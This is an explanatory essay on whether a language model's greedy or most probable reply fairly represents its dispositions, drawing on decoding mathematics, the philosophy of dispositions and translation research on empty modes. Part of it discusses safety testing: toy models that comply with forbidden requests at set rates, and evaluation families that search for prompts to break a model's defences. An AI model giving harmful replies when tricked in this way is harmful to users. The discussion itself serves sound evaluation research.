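# Is a language model's most probable output a fair picture of its dispositions?

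## What is a language model's most probable output?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. For any prompt, such as a question typed into a chatbot, the model defines a probability for every possible reply, and a separate procedure then picks one. The model's most probable output is, loosely, the reply with the highest probability. But the phrase can mean the reply produced by always picking the most likely next word, the most likely reply as a whole, or the most likely kind of reply. These can differ even for the same model and prompt.

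The ambiguity matters because many tests record a single reply to each prompt, produced by picking the most likely next word at every step. Researchers treat that reply as evidence of what the model can do and, in safety tests, of its dispositions. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as refusing when a user asks for help with a weapon. These tests inform judgements about alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

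### From a prompt to the probability of a reply

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, each of them a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The result is a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each token that could come next. Choosing a token from this list is a separate decision, as Aboulalaâ stresses, and there are several ways to make it.

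Once the procedure has chosen a token, it appends the token to the text and runs the model again, which yields a new list of probabilities for the next position. One token in the vocabulary marks the end of the reply, and generation stops when it comes up. Since every list depends on the tokens before it, the probability of a whole reply is a product. For a prompt x and a reply made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

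P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". If a reply starts with "I" with probability 0.55, and "cannot" follows "I" with probability 0.6, then replies that start with "I cannot" have a total probability of 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33.

These products shrink fast. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Almost any particular long reply is therefore improbable, and even the most probable one may be. Because the products get so small, software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

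### Sampling, temperature and greedy decoding

The most direct way to choose a token is sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line, so even if it is the most probable token, more than half of the throws land on other tokens.

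Sampling draws each token from the model's probabilities given the tokens already in place, so by the chain rule the finished reply is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole replies. This doesn't require listing all the possible replies. A reply with probability 0.33 will turn up in about 33% of a long series of runs.

Most systems let the user adjust the probabilities before the draw. The commonest adjustment is temperature, written T. It raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again:

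new probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, then at T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares them to 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing by their sum, 0.52, gives about 0.69 and 0.31, which makes the likelier token even more likely. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, and the probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45. A temperature of 1 leaves the original probabilities unchanged. Because such settings change how often each reply appears, a model's output distribution (the probabilities of all its possible replies to one prompt) is well defined only when the sampling settings are stated.

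As the temperature T falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The formula can't be used at T = 0, because it would divide by zero, but in the limit the model always picks the most probable next token. This is called greedy decoding, or often "temperature 0". It involves no random choice, so in principle the same prompt always leads to the same reply, although in practice runs at temperature 0 can differ.

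### Three senses of "most probable output"

The **greedy reply** is what greedy decoding produces. Every token in it was the favourite at its own position, given the tokens before it.

The **mode** is the complete reply with the highest probability of all. It is tempting to suppose that greedy decoding finds it, and sometimes it does. But a token can lead at the first position because it opens a great many different replies, none of which is likely taken alone, while a token in second place may open a single reply that is very likely indeed. Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, illustrate this with an imaginary model and a prompt that asks for the shortest name of a US president. The likeliest first token is "Ja", so greedy decoding ends up with "James". Yet the likeliest complete answer is "John", which starts with a less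 likely token. (Neither was the right answer, which was "Joe".)

Finding the mode for certain would mean comparing far too many candidates. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of just 20 tokens, so Josifoski and colleagues call exact search intractable. They also note that the output of greedy decoding can be less probable than the mode by any margin. Beam search is a compromise that keeps several promising partial replies at each step. It found "John" in their example, but it is not guaranteed to find the mode in general. The mode is also not always worth finding, because for many models it is an empty or endlessly repetitive text.

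The greedy reply and the mode are both single strings of tokens. For most purposes, and certainly for safety, we care about the act a string performs. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I'm not able to assist" are different strings but the same refusal. Biderman and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty in evaluating language models, because one idea can be worded in many ways and no automatic method is fully reliable at recognising that two wordings match. An evaluator has to sort replies into behaviour classes, which are sets of replies that count as the same act, such as all refusals. The total probability of a class is its behaviour rate. The **majority behaviour** is the class with the highest rate for a given prompt. If there are more than two classes, that rate may be less than half.

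Unlike the other two, the majority behaviour depends on a human judgement about which replies count as the same behaviour. For example, someone must decide whether a reply that opens with an apology and then supplies half of the instructions is a refusal. The mode needs no such judgement, but it treats every change of wording as a different outcome.

### Two toy models

An invented example shows how much these senses can differ. Suppose a user asks for instructions that the developer wants the model to withhold. The model can refuse in exactly one wording or comply in any of 1,000 equally likely wordings.

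Model A starts its reply with "I" with probability 0.55 and with "Sure" with probability 0.45. "Sure" always leads to compliance. After "I" there are two possible tokens: "cannot", with probability 0.6, which leads to the refusal, and "can", with probability 0.4, which leads to compliance. The chain rule then gives:

- refusal: 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33
- compliance: 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67

Greedy decoding picks "I" (0.55 against 0.45) and then "cannot" (0.6 against 0.4), so it produces the refusal. The refusal is also the mode. Its probability is 0.33, nearly 500 times that of any one compliant wording (0.67 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00067). But the model complies in 67% of sampled replies.

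The mode and greedy decoding mislead here for different reasons. Compliance splits its probability among many wordings, so no single compliant reply is as probable as the refusal, and the refusal is the mode. Greedy decoding reaches the refusal because some compliant replies also start with "I". Those replies have a total probability of 0.22 and the refusal has 0.33. Neither would beat "Sure" (0.45) alone, but together they make "I" the most probable first token. Greedy decoding therefore picks "I", then follows the refusal from the second token on.

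Model B starts with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and then always complies. Otherwise, with probability 0.4, it refuses. Greedy decoding picks "Sure", so the greedy reply complies, as most sampled replies do. The mode is still the refusal, because it has probability 0.4 and each compliant wording has a probability of only 0.0006.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy reply | refusal | compliance |
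| Mode | refusal | refusal |
| Majority behaviour | compliance | compliance |
| Refusal rate, sampling at T = 1 | 33% | 40% |
| Refusal rate, sampling at T = 0.5 | 41% | 31% |
| Refusal rate, greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

The last three rows are relevant to testing. At a temperature of 1, Model A is less safe than Model B because it gives the forbidden instructions more often. Yet a test that records one greedy reply would give Model A a perfect score on this prompt and Model B a zero. Lowering the temperature alone is enough to reverse the order, since the formula then favours the leading token at each position more strongly. By T = 0.5, Model A already refuses more often than Model B. Model B's greedy reply matches its majority behaviour, but it doesn't show that 40% of the model's replies are refusals.

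The numbers are made up, chosen so that the three senses give different results. They show that such cases are possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often real models resemble them.

### The custom of testing with one greedy reply

Greedy decoding with a single reply per prompt has been a common way to test language models, partly because it is the default in widely used software. One example is Transformers, a programming library that many researchers use to run openly available models. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives greedy decoding as the default, and users must switch sampling on.

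The same holds for the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a popular program for running capability tests, which measure what a model is able to do. Biderman and colleagues, who develop it, write that each test comes with a default configuration meant to reflect good practice in the field, so its defaults are some evidence of what that practice is. A copy of the harness's source code on Hugging Face shows that it turns sampling off when a text-generation test leaves the generation settings blank. The default is one run per question, according to the *Task Configuration Reference* of lm-evaluation-harness. Users can choose more runs, and they can sample, but code in the harness's *Entry Points* documentation includes a reminder that they must turn sampling on explicitly to get anything other than greedy decoding.

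For many multiple-choice questions, the test harness doesn't have the model generate text. It computes the log-probability of each listed answer and counts the highest as the model's choice. This is also a kind of mode, taken over a handful of options instead of all possible replies. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the raw figures tend to favour answers with shorter wording. Biderman and colleagues describe several corrections for length.

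Individual benchmarks override the defaults. *Cost-Effective Hyperparameter Optimization for Large Language Model Generation Inference* (2023) lists the settings of HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. They include a temperature of 0 for mathematics problems, 0.2 for two programming tests and 0.3 for summaries of news articles. Temperatures of 0.2 and 0.3 are low, but the model still samples instead of always choosing the most probable token. For example, if the choice is between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.2 changes these to about 0.88 and 0.12. A common reason for choosing temperature 0 is reproducibility. NVIDIA's *Custom Task Evaluation*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, recommends it for this reason.

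For safety tests, the best evidence concerns robustness, meaning a model's ability to stay safe when users try to trick it into harmful replies. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) calls greedy decoding "currently the dominant setup" in this research. This is the judgement of specialists in a position paper, not a count of published tests. One family of methods searches for a prompt that should break the model's defences, then tries the finished prompt with one greedy reply. Another family queries the model repeatedly until a harmful reply appears or the budget runs out. Success rates from the two families measure different things, and Beyer and colleagues want researchers to distinguish between them.

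They also object that greedy decoding does not match how people use chatbots, which normally sample their replies. Some popular models do sample by default. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model* (2025) lists a temperature of 0.6 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, along with a setting that discards the least likely tokens before each draw. With those settings, each reply is a fresh draw from a distribution, so the single string from a greedy test may not resemble what most users see.

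A test at greedy decoding shows exactly what text a model produces when it picks the most likely token at every step. Developers, regulators and users mostly want to know something broader, which is what the model is disposed to do when people use it. They might judge that from its single most probable output, its typical outputs, or its whole output distribution. Is the greedy reply close enough to the rest to stand in for them, or does it make models look better or worse aligned than they are?

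## What is a disposition, and what would a fair picture of one show?

Whether one greedy reply can represent a model's dispositions depends on what a disposition is. Philosophers have worked on that question for about a century, usually using glasses, wires and lumps of sugar as examples. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because fragility concerns what would or could happen to it. Likewise, a model may be disposed to give instructions for a weapon even if nobody has ever asked it for them.

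### Dispositions as conditionals

The simplest account turns a disposition into an "if" sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among those who accepted it, under the name of the simple conditional analysis:

A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M were C to occur.

On one account, a thing is disposed to give response M in circumstance C if and only if it would give M if C occurred. Philosophers call the response the manifestation. A glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. A safety test that uses one greedy reply works the same way, since the tester supplies C as a prompt and checks whether M follows.

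Two kinds of cases challenge the analysis. In the first, a dead wire is attached to a device, called a fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live at that instant. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so the conditional is true, yet the wire is dead. In the second, something called a mask blocks the response without changing the disposition. For example, a fragile glass in thick packing material would survive a blow, but it is still fragile. A filter that deletes a chatbot's harmful replies before the user sees them is also a mask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers defend the analysis by redescribing the cases, holding that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing.

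Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, considers an ordinary glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck. He argues that it is false that the glass would break if struck, because there is a 10% chance that it would survive. But the glass is surely fragile, and if it survives a blow we call it lucky. Hájek coined the word "minkish" for dispositions that a thing has but might not display when the conditions for them arise, and he thinks they are everywhere.

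### Sure-fire dispositions and propensities

A sure-fire disposition shows itself every time the circumstances are right, while a probabilistic disposition, or propensity, produces its response only with a certain probability. Jansen points out in *On Ascribing Dispositions* that the two call for different tests. One lump of sugar that stays whole in water under the right conditions refutes the claim that sugar has a sure-fire disposition to dissolve in water. A single trial is only weak evidence about a propensity, because a missing response doesn't show that the propensity is missing, and a response doesn't show how strong it is. Physicists therefore have to observe a huge number of atoms to measure the half-life of a uranium isotope.

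Jansen also warns against inferring a propensity from every percentage. Only some people can taste a certain rat poison, but they are always the same people, so it would be wrong to say that each person has some chance of tasting it. Aspirin fails for some patients because they lack the receptors it needs. He concludes that aspirin has a sure-fire disposition to cure headaches under conditions that only some patients meet.

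The same ambiguity affects safety scores. Suppose that sampled replies to a set of 1,000 prompts are harmful 10% of the time. We can't tell from this rate whether the model has a 0.1 probability of replying harmfully to each prompt, or always replies harmfully to 100 of the prompts and never to the other 900. If the greedy reply matches the majority behaviour on each prompt, a greedy test would measure a harm rate of 0% in the first case and the correct 10% in the second.

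### A glass that breaks one time in ten

Most of us would call a glass fragile, and handle it with care, if each short drop onto a table had a one in ten chance of breaking it. Yet the most probable result of any one drop is that the glass survives.

The simple conditional analysis gets this glass wrong, since it is false that the glass would break if someone dropped it. Adding "probably" makes the analysis worse, because the glass would probably survive and so would count as disposed to survive and not disposed to break. Hájek allows that a disposition may be less likely to show itself than not. We might say that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked, even if they do so less than half the time, because we are comparing them with more docile snakes.

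*On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) proposes an account that fits such cases better. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman object, among other things, that conditional analyses have trouble with comparisons, because a conditional is simply true or false, while fragility comes in degrees. On their account, a thing is disposed to M when C if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for C to come about, such as a drop from a certain height, at a certain angle, onto a certain surface. The suitable proportion depends on the context. In one of their examples, Fred becomes violent on about a third of evenings, and we would still say that he is disposed to become violent in the evening.

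Breaking in one in ten cases could therefore be enough for the glass to be disposed to break. But if the glass has a 10% chance of breaking however we drop it, there is no case in which it definitely *would* break, so the proportion is zero and the account fails. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, finds this problem in an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every drop. She solves it by specifying each case in enough detail to include the outcome of the chance event. Our glass then breaks in a tenth of the cases, which matches its 10% chance of breaking.

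Two objections remain. Vetter asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for, since by her estimate it would have to range from under 1% for some dispositions to 70% or more for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are infinitely many possible cases and no obvious way to measure what share of them a given group makes up.

Barbara Vetter's own view, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, departs further from the "if" sentence. She argues that to be fragile is to be able to break easily. Fragility is a disposition to break, with no particular trigger, and one thing is more fragile than another if it breaks in more of the relevant possible cases. These include all the cases in which a glass just stands on a shelf, so even a delicate champagne glass stays whole in most of them. It is still fragile because it breaks in more cases than bricks and steel bridges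 do. Some other words have weaker requirements. A thing is breakable if it breaks in even one possible case, so a single actual breakage is enough to show that it is breakable.

On Vetter's account, the strength of a disposition also depends on the variety of situations that trigger it. In her example, Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her and at no other time. Betty sometimes gets angry when someone shouts, stares, or politely asks her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry equally often, we would call Betty more irascible, because it is harder to avoid making her angry.

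So a glass that breaks in one drop out of ten can count as fragile on both the proportional and the graded account. Only the conditional account, with or without "probably", makes fragility depend on what happens in most drops.

### A model that gives a harmful reply one time in ten

Suppose a chatbot responds to a certain request by refusing with probability 0.9 and giving a harmful reply with probability 0.1. If 1,000 people send that request, about 100 of them will get the harmful reply. Is the model disposed to give harmful replies to this request?

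A model that gives a harmful reply to a request one time in ten isn't disposed to do so on the simple conditional analysis, but it may well be on the proportional account. For a language model, a fully specific case is the prompt together with the "random" numbers that the sampler uses, which computers usually produce from a fixed formula and a starting number, the seed. For a single prompt, the model's own probabilities give the proportion of cases that produce a harmful reply. The proportion across every way of making the request is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the wordings or an agreed weight for each. On Vetter's account, we would compare the model with others. One harmful reply in ten is a lot if similar models give one in 10,000, and it is worse if it happens with many different requests.

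There is a natural argument for the opposite view, on which the model is disposed to refuse and the harmful replies are just noise from the sampler. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A disposition belongs to the thing that has it, so a model's dispositions depend only on its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.
2. The weights and the prompt fix the probability of every reply. Which reply a user gets depends on random numbers from the sampler.
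3. So the differences between replies to the same prompt come from the sampler, not from the model.
4. What comes from the sampler is noise, and a fair description of the model leaves it out.
5. Without the noise, what remains is the behaviour that has the most probability.
6. Therefore the model's disposition is its majority behaviour, which in this case is refusal.

The first premise is open to dispute. Hájek points out that a match in an ordinary kitchen is disposed to light, while an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. But the argument fails even if we grant that premise, because step 3 treats two questions as one. The random numbers explain why one user got the harmful reply and the next did not, but not why one user in ten gets it. With the same sampler, a model that refuses 99.9% of the time would give harmful replies to only one user in 1,000, so the weights make the difference. Noise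 also tends to average out, as it does over many readings from an unreliable thermometer. Over many replies, the harmful share settles at 10%, not at zero.

Step 5 also has a problem, because without a sampler a model produces only probabilities and no behaviour. "Always take the most likely option" is a rule from outside the weights, just as "draw at random" is. Always taking the most likely option also doesn't always lead to the majority behaviour, as the toy example of Model A showed.

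The sampler is better seen as part of the system that acts, because weights alone never refuse or comply with a request. Hájek describes two ways of handling a disposition that depends on its surroundings, and both work here. We can ascribe the disposition to the larger system, meaning the model plus its sampler. Or we can include the surroundings in the circumstances and say that the model is disposed to give harmful replies to this request *when sampled at temperature 1*. The rate of harmful replies is the same either way, but the first description makes it easier to see who can change it. A company that lowers its chatbot's temperature alters what the chatbot is disposed to do without changing the weights.

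### From output probabilities to a state of the model

One worry behind the noise argument is real. Sampler settings can change the picture a great deal, so it is unclear which settings show the model as it is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss this problem for credences, which are degrees of confidence in a proposition. They write about belief rather than conduct, but the inference is similar, since researchers use output probabilities to draw conclusions about a standing state of the model.

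That inference needs what they call a bridge principle, a rule for deriving a credence from token probabilities. They try three. For example, a model asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* might have these (invented) probabilities for the first token of its answer: 0.50 for "Yes", 0.20 for other affirmative words such as "sure", 0.20 for "No" and its equivalents, 0.06 for "probably", and 0.04 for irrelevant words.

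- The simple principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.50. It fails because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the proposition just as well.
- The additive principle adds up all the affirmative words, which gives 0.70. It fails because some probability goes to words like "triangle", which neither affirm nor deny anything, so the totals for yes and no don't add up to 1.
- The normalised principle divides the affirmative total by the total for yes and no together, which gives 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78. It fails because it ignores "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the question.

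Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. They add that rewording the question changes the probabilities, so any rule for combining them arbitrarily favors one wording.

Behaviour rates share some of these problems. We have to group replies into a behaviour class, just as we have to add up the equivalents of "Yes". A reply that apologises and then supplies half of the instructions is hard to classify, as "probably" is. The problem of rewording also applies in full. But we don't need to infer a hidden mental state from a behaviour rate. If we are worried about the harmful text itself, its probability is already the quantity we want for that prompt.

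Keeling and Street's other concern is distortion. If a model has credences, they are presumably in its weights, whereas the user picks the temperature. The user may also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. With p close to 0, almost any model will give highly consistent answers, whatever its credences are. The effect on our chatbot is easy to work out if we assume that its first token decides between refusal (0.9) and harm (0.1):

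| Sampling settings | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 25% |
| Temperature 1 | 10% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 2.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.8 | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% |

Keeling and Street suggest that one combination of settings is not arbitrary, namely the temperature used in training, typically 1, with p = 1 so that no token is cut off. Those settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned, so they are a good choice if we want to know what is in the weights. For the risk to users, the right settings are the ones the chatbot runs with. In this example, a service that samples at temperature 0.6 would expose its users to a quarter of the harm.

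Keeling and Street say that even with those settings, nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should track its credences. Smolin and Wilder's newer paper, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), tests whether some of a model's answers can be used to predict others. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, and asked for 16 different judgements or decisions about each case, all at temperature 1. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. It ranked the withheld answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but much less often for weaker ones. This suggests that a stable state can lie behind varied answers and that researchers can estimate it by treating each answer as a noisy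 measurement, though it doesn't prove that the models have beliefs in the way people do.

### "Propensity" in AI research

AI researchers have recently adopted the term "propensity". Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour", including biases, habits of style and alignment with values. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. They prefer "propensity" to "alignment", which they consider more loaded, and provide test materials for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to altruism.

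In this work a propensity is a position on a scale, written θ, which researchers infer from answers to many questions. Unlike a capability, it can be too high as well as too low. One question offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a reckless system and an overcautious one will both get it wrong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and model the chance of success as

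P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how steep it is, and A scales the result so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits. They used prompts to push six families of models towards one end or the other of four such scales. Estimates of θ from one set of questions then predicted behaviour on tasks that had played no part in the estimate.

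This notion is broader than Jansen's. For Jansen, a propensity is the probability of one response in one set of circumstances, so our chatbot has a propensity of 0.1 to give a harmful reply to that request. For these researchers, it is a trait that shows up across many situations, so they would learn little about it from a single prompt, however often they repeated it. One reply to one prompt can't establish a propensity under either definition.

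### Three standards of fairness

What a fair picture of a disposition has to show depends on how we want to use it. One possible standard is that it should predict the next reply. The majority behaviour meets this standard as well as any single description can. Someone who always bets that our chatbot will refuse is right 90% of the time. Someone who bets on harm at random one time in ten, to match the true rate, is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A greedy reply also meets this standard if it belongs to the majority behaviour.

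If a fair picture has to show the rate of harm, the majority behaviour is a poor guide. A chatbot that gives harmful replies 0.1%, 10% or 49% of the time still refuses most of the time, so we can't use its majority behaviour to tell whether it is fairly safe or dangerous. A single sampled reply is no better, but the proportion of harmful replies across many samples approaches the true rate, while repeating a greedy test doesn't improve the estimate.

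The most demanding standard is that the picture should show what can happen at all. One example is enough to show that a response is possible, because, Jansen reasons, a thing that has displayed a response in certain circumstances must have had a disposition that allows for it. But the absence of examples doesn't show that a response is impossible. A set of 30 sampled replies would miss our chatbot's harmful behaviour about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), and would usually miss behaviour that is much rarer.

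Taken literally, though, this standard is too strict. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can produce any text unless its settings cut off unlikely tokens, just as nearly everything is breakable. To be useful, the standard has to be closer to Vetter's "can easily", with a threshold that depends on how many people will make the request and how much damage one harmful reply could do.

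## Why is the single most probable text so often empty or repetitive?

A behaviour rate depends on all of a model's replies to a prompt. The mode is only one of those replies, and for many prompts it is very odd. Translation researchers saw the first signs of this around 2017, when they let beam search keep more partial translations. This brought the search closer to the mode, but the translations often became shorter and worse. Two years later, researchers used an exact search and found that the most probable translation was often empty, which explained the earlier results.

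### Exact search in translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a translation model. A text can only become less probable as it grows, so once the search has found a complete translation with a probability of, say, 1 in 5,000, it can discard any unfinished translation less probable than that, along with every way of finishing it. This rules out enough candidates to make exact search possible, though exact search is still too slow for everyday translation.

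The most probable output was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, containing only the end marker. The table compares three search methods. BLEU measures how closely translations match a human translator's wording, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (10 partial texts) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
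| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Exact search always found the mode, but its translations were by far the worst. The other two methods worked well only because they usually failed to find the mode. The mode was empty more often for long inputs, including almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. Three other translation models with different designs had empty modes for between 26% and 48% of sentences.

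Banning empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the English sentence, many of the most probable ones were still less than half as long as the original. But when they fixed the length to match the human translation, the most probable text scored slightly better than the output of beam search (37.9 against 37.0, on about half of the test sentences). So high probability did go with good quality among texts of the right length, and the problem came from comparing long texts with short ones.

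### Loops in open-ended writing

Continuing a story leaves a writer far more freedom than translating, which has to stick to the source. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied open-ended writing with GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released that year. For each method of choosing tokens, they gave the model the openings of web documents and collected 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

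By that measure, 74% of the greedy continuations and 29% of those from beam search with 16 partial texts were repetitive. The rate was 0.28% for human writing and 0.22% for plain sampling. In one example, beam search continued a news story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over.

Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next repetition more probable, and this held for most of the phrases they tried. Sampling can break out of the resulting loop by drawing a less likely token, but greedy decoding can't, because it always picks the most probable one.

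The greedy texts were also far more predictable than human writing. The geometric mean probability of a token was about 0.67 in the greedy texts and 0.08 in the human ones. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, people would rarely write a text in which every word is the expected one.

These loops aren't necessarily the most probable texts. For the unicorn story, a stronger beam search, which kept 64 or more partial texts, stopped without adding anything. Stahlberg and Byrne had found the same empty output in translation.

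Text from plain sampling rarely looped, but it often drifted into nonsense, because thousands of very unlikely tokens together have enough probability that one is occasionally chosen. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling to exclude those tokens.

### How little probability the mode holds

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that a model whose most probable translation is empty isn't necessarily bad at translating, or even inclined to write too little. ("MAP decoding" means searching for the mode.) They trained models to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English, and drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence.

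The probability was spread very thinly. For sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations among the 1,000 samples together accounted for between 16% and 58% of the probability, depending on the language pair. For less familiar sentences in Sinhala and Nepali, they accounted for less than 1%. The empty translation came up at least once for between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the test, and for those sentences it appeared only about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples on average.

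The samples also resembled human translations fairly closely in length and word choice, while beam search usually produced shorter texts. A model can therefore have an empty mode even though nearly all its samples are of normal length. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode holds so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary", and that we should judge a model by many samples.

A random sample isn't necessarily the best translation to give a user. On average, single samples scored clearly worse than beam search on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations (22.4 against 28.6 on the less familiar sentences). But a safety test tries to describe what a model tends to produce, which is a different task from producing one good text.

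### Empty modes in instruction-following models

These early results came from translation models and GPT-2, so later and larger models might not have the problem. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) adapted the exact search to three models with 7 billion weights each. That is small by today's standards, but over 20 times the size of the other models searched in the paper. The first, Meta's LLaMA, was trained only to continue text. The other two, Alpaca and Guanaco, are versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions and conversations. All three received the same 1,000 instructions.

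| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

An empty reply was LLaMA's most probable output for most prompts, but sampling from the model would hardly ever produce one. Training on full replies made it much rarer for the most probable output to be empty, but it still happened for some prompts.

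The non-empty modes were often good answers, but for 46 prompts Alpaca's mode was a tag meaning "no output". LLaMA's modes often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's often copied part of it. The prompts that gave LLaMA a non-empty mode were usually factual questions with a single answer. Those that gave Alpaca and Guanaco empty modes were generally more open-ended.

Yoshida and colleagues also examined cases where a translation model's most probable output was empty. For one Chinese headline about a bombing at a tourist site in Thailand, the empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable translation of exactly 12 tokens was a good one, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 1 in 15,000. The empty text was more than five times as probable.

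### Errors in the model

Stahlberg and Byrne attributed the problem to the model. In their view, a model that rates an empty text as the best translation has failed to learn that a translation must convey the meaning of the source, and better modelling should remove its bias toward short texts.

This is hard to test with real language because nobody knows the true probability of every sentence. In *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021) built a miniature language with a vocabulary of 7 tokens and texts of at most 10 tokens. It allows only about 12 million texts, few enough to rank them all. They chose the true probabilities, drew training data from them, trained small networks on the data, and then searched the networks for probable texts. At each stage, they checked how far down the new ranking they had to go to recover the texts originally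 at the top.

In experiments by Kulikov and colleagues, the most probable texts dropped in rank at every stage, including data collection, before any network was involved. Training sometimes made the drops worse and sometimes reduced them. The drops were largest when the true probabilities combined regular patterns with arbitrary exceptions, which the researchers consider closest to real language. So when a model's most probable text is strange, the cause may be the model, the data or the search.

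### Side effects of generalisation

*The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) offers a second explanation. Most contexts occur only once in the training data, each with one continuation. A model that learned just those continuations would be useless on new text, so it has to treat different contexts as alike. "He painted the old" and "He repaired the old" can reasonably share the continuations "house", "fence" and "barn". But the model may also group contexts that have less in common, which gives some probability to words that don't fit.

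Over a long text these small leaks add up, spreading probability over more texts and leaving less for each good one. Eikema notes that this need not produce a bad mode, but it makes one more likely, because a bad text then needs less probability to be the most probable. On this view good modes are possible, but we shouldn't expect them on unfamiliar inputs. Eikema presents this as a hypothesis and leaves the testing to others.

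### A perfect model with a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that even if a model has learned the probabilities in its data perfectly, a little noise of the right kind in that data is enough to make its most probable text a bad one.

Suppose that there are N good replies to a prompt, all equally likely. A fraction ε of the training examples is faulty, and each faulty example contains one of M bad replies, also equally likely. A perfect model then assigns these probabilities:

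- each good reply: (1 − ε) ÷ N
- each bad reply: ε ÷ M

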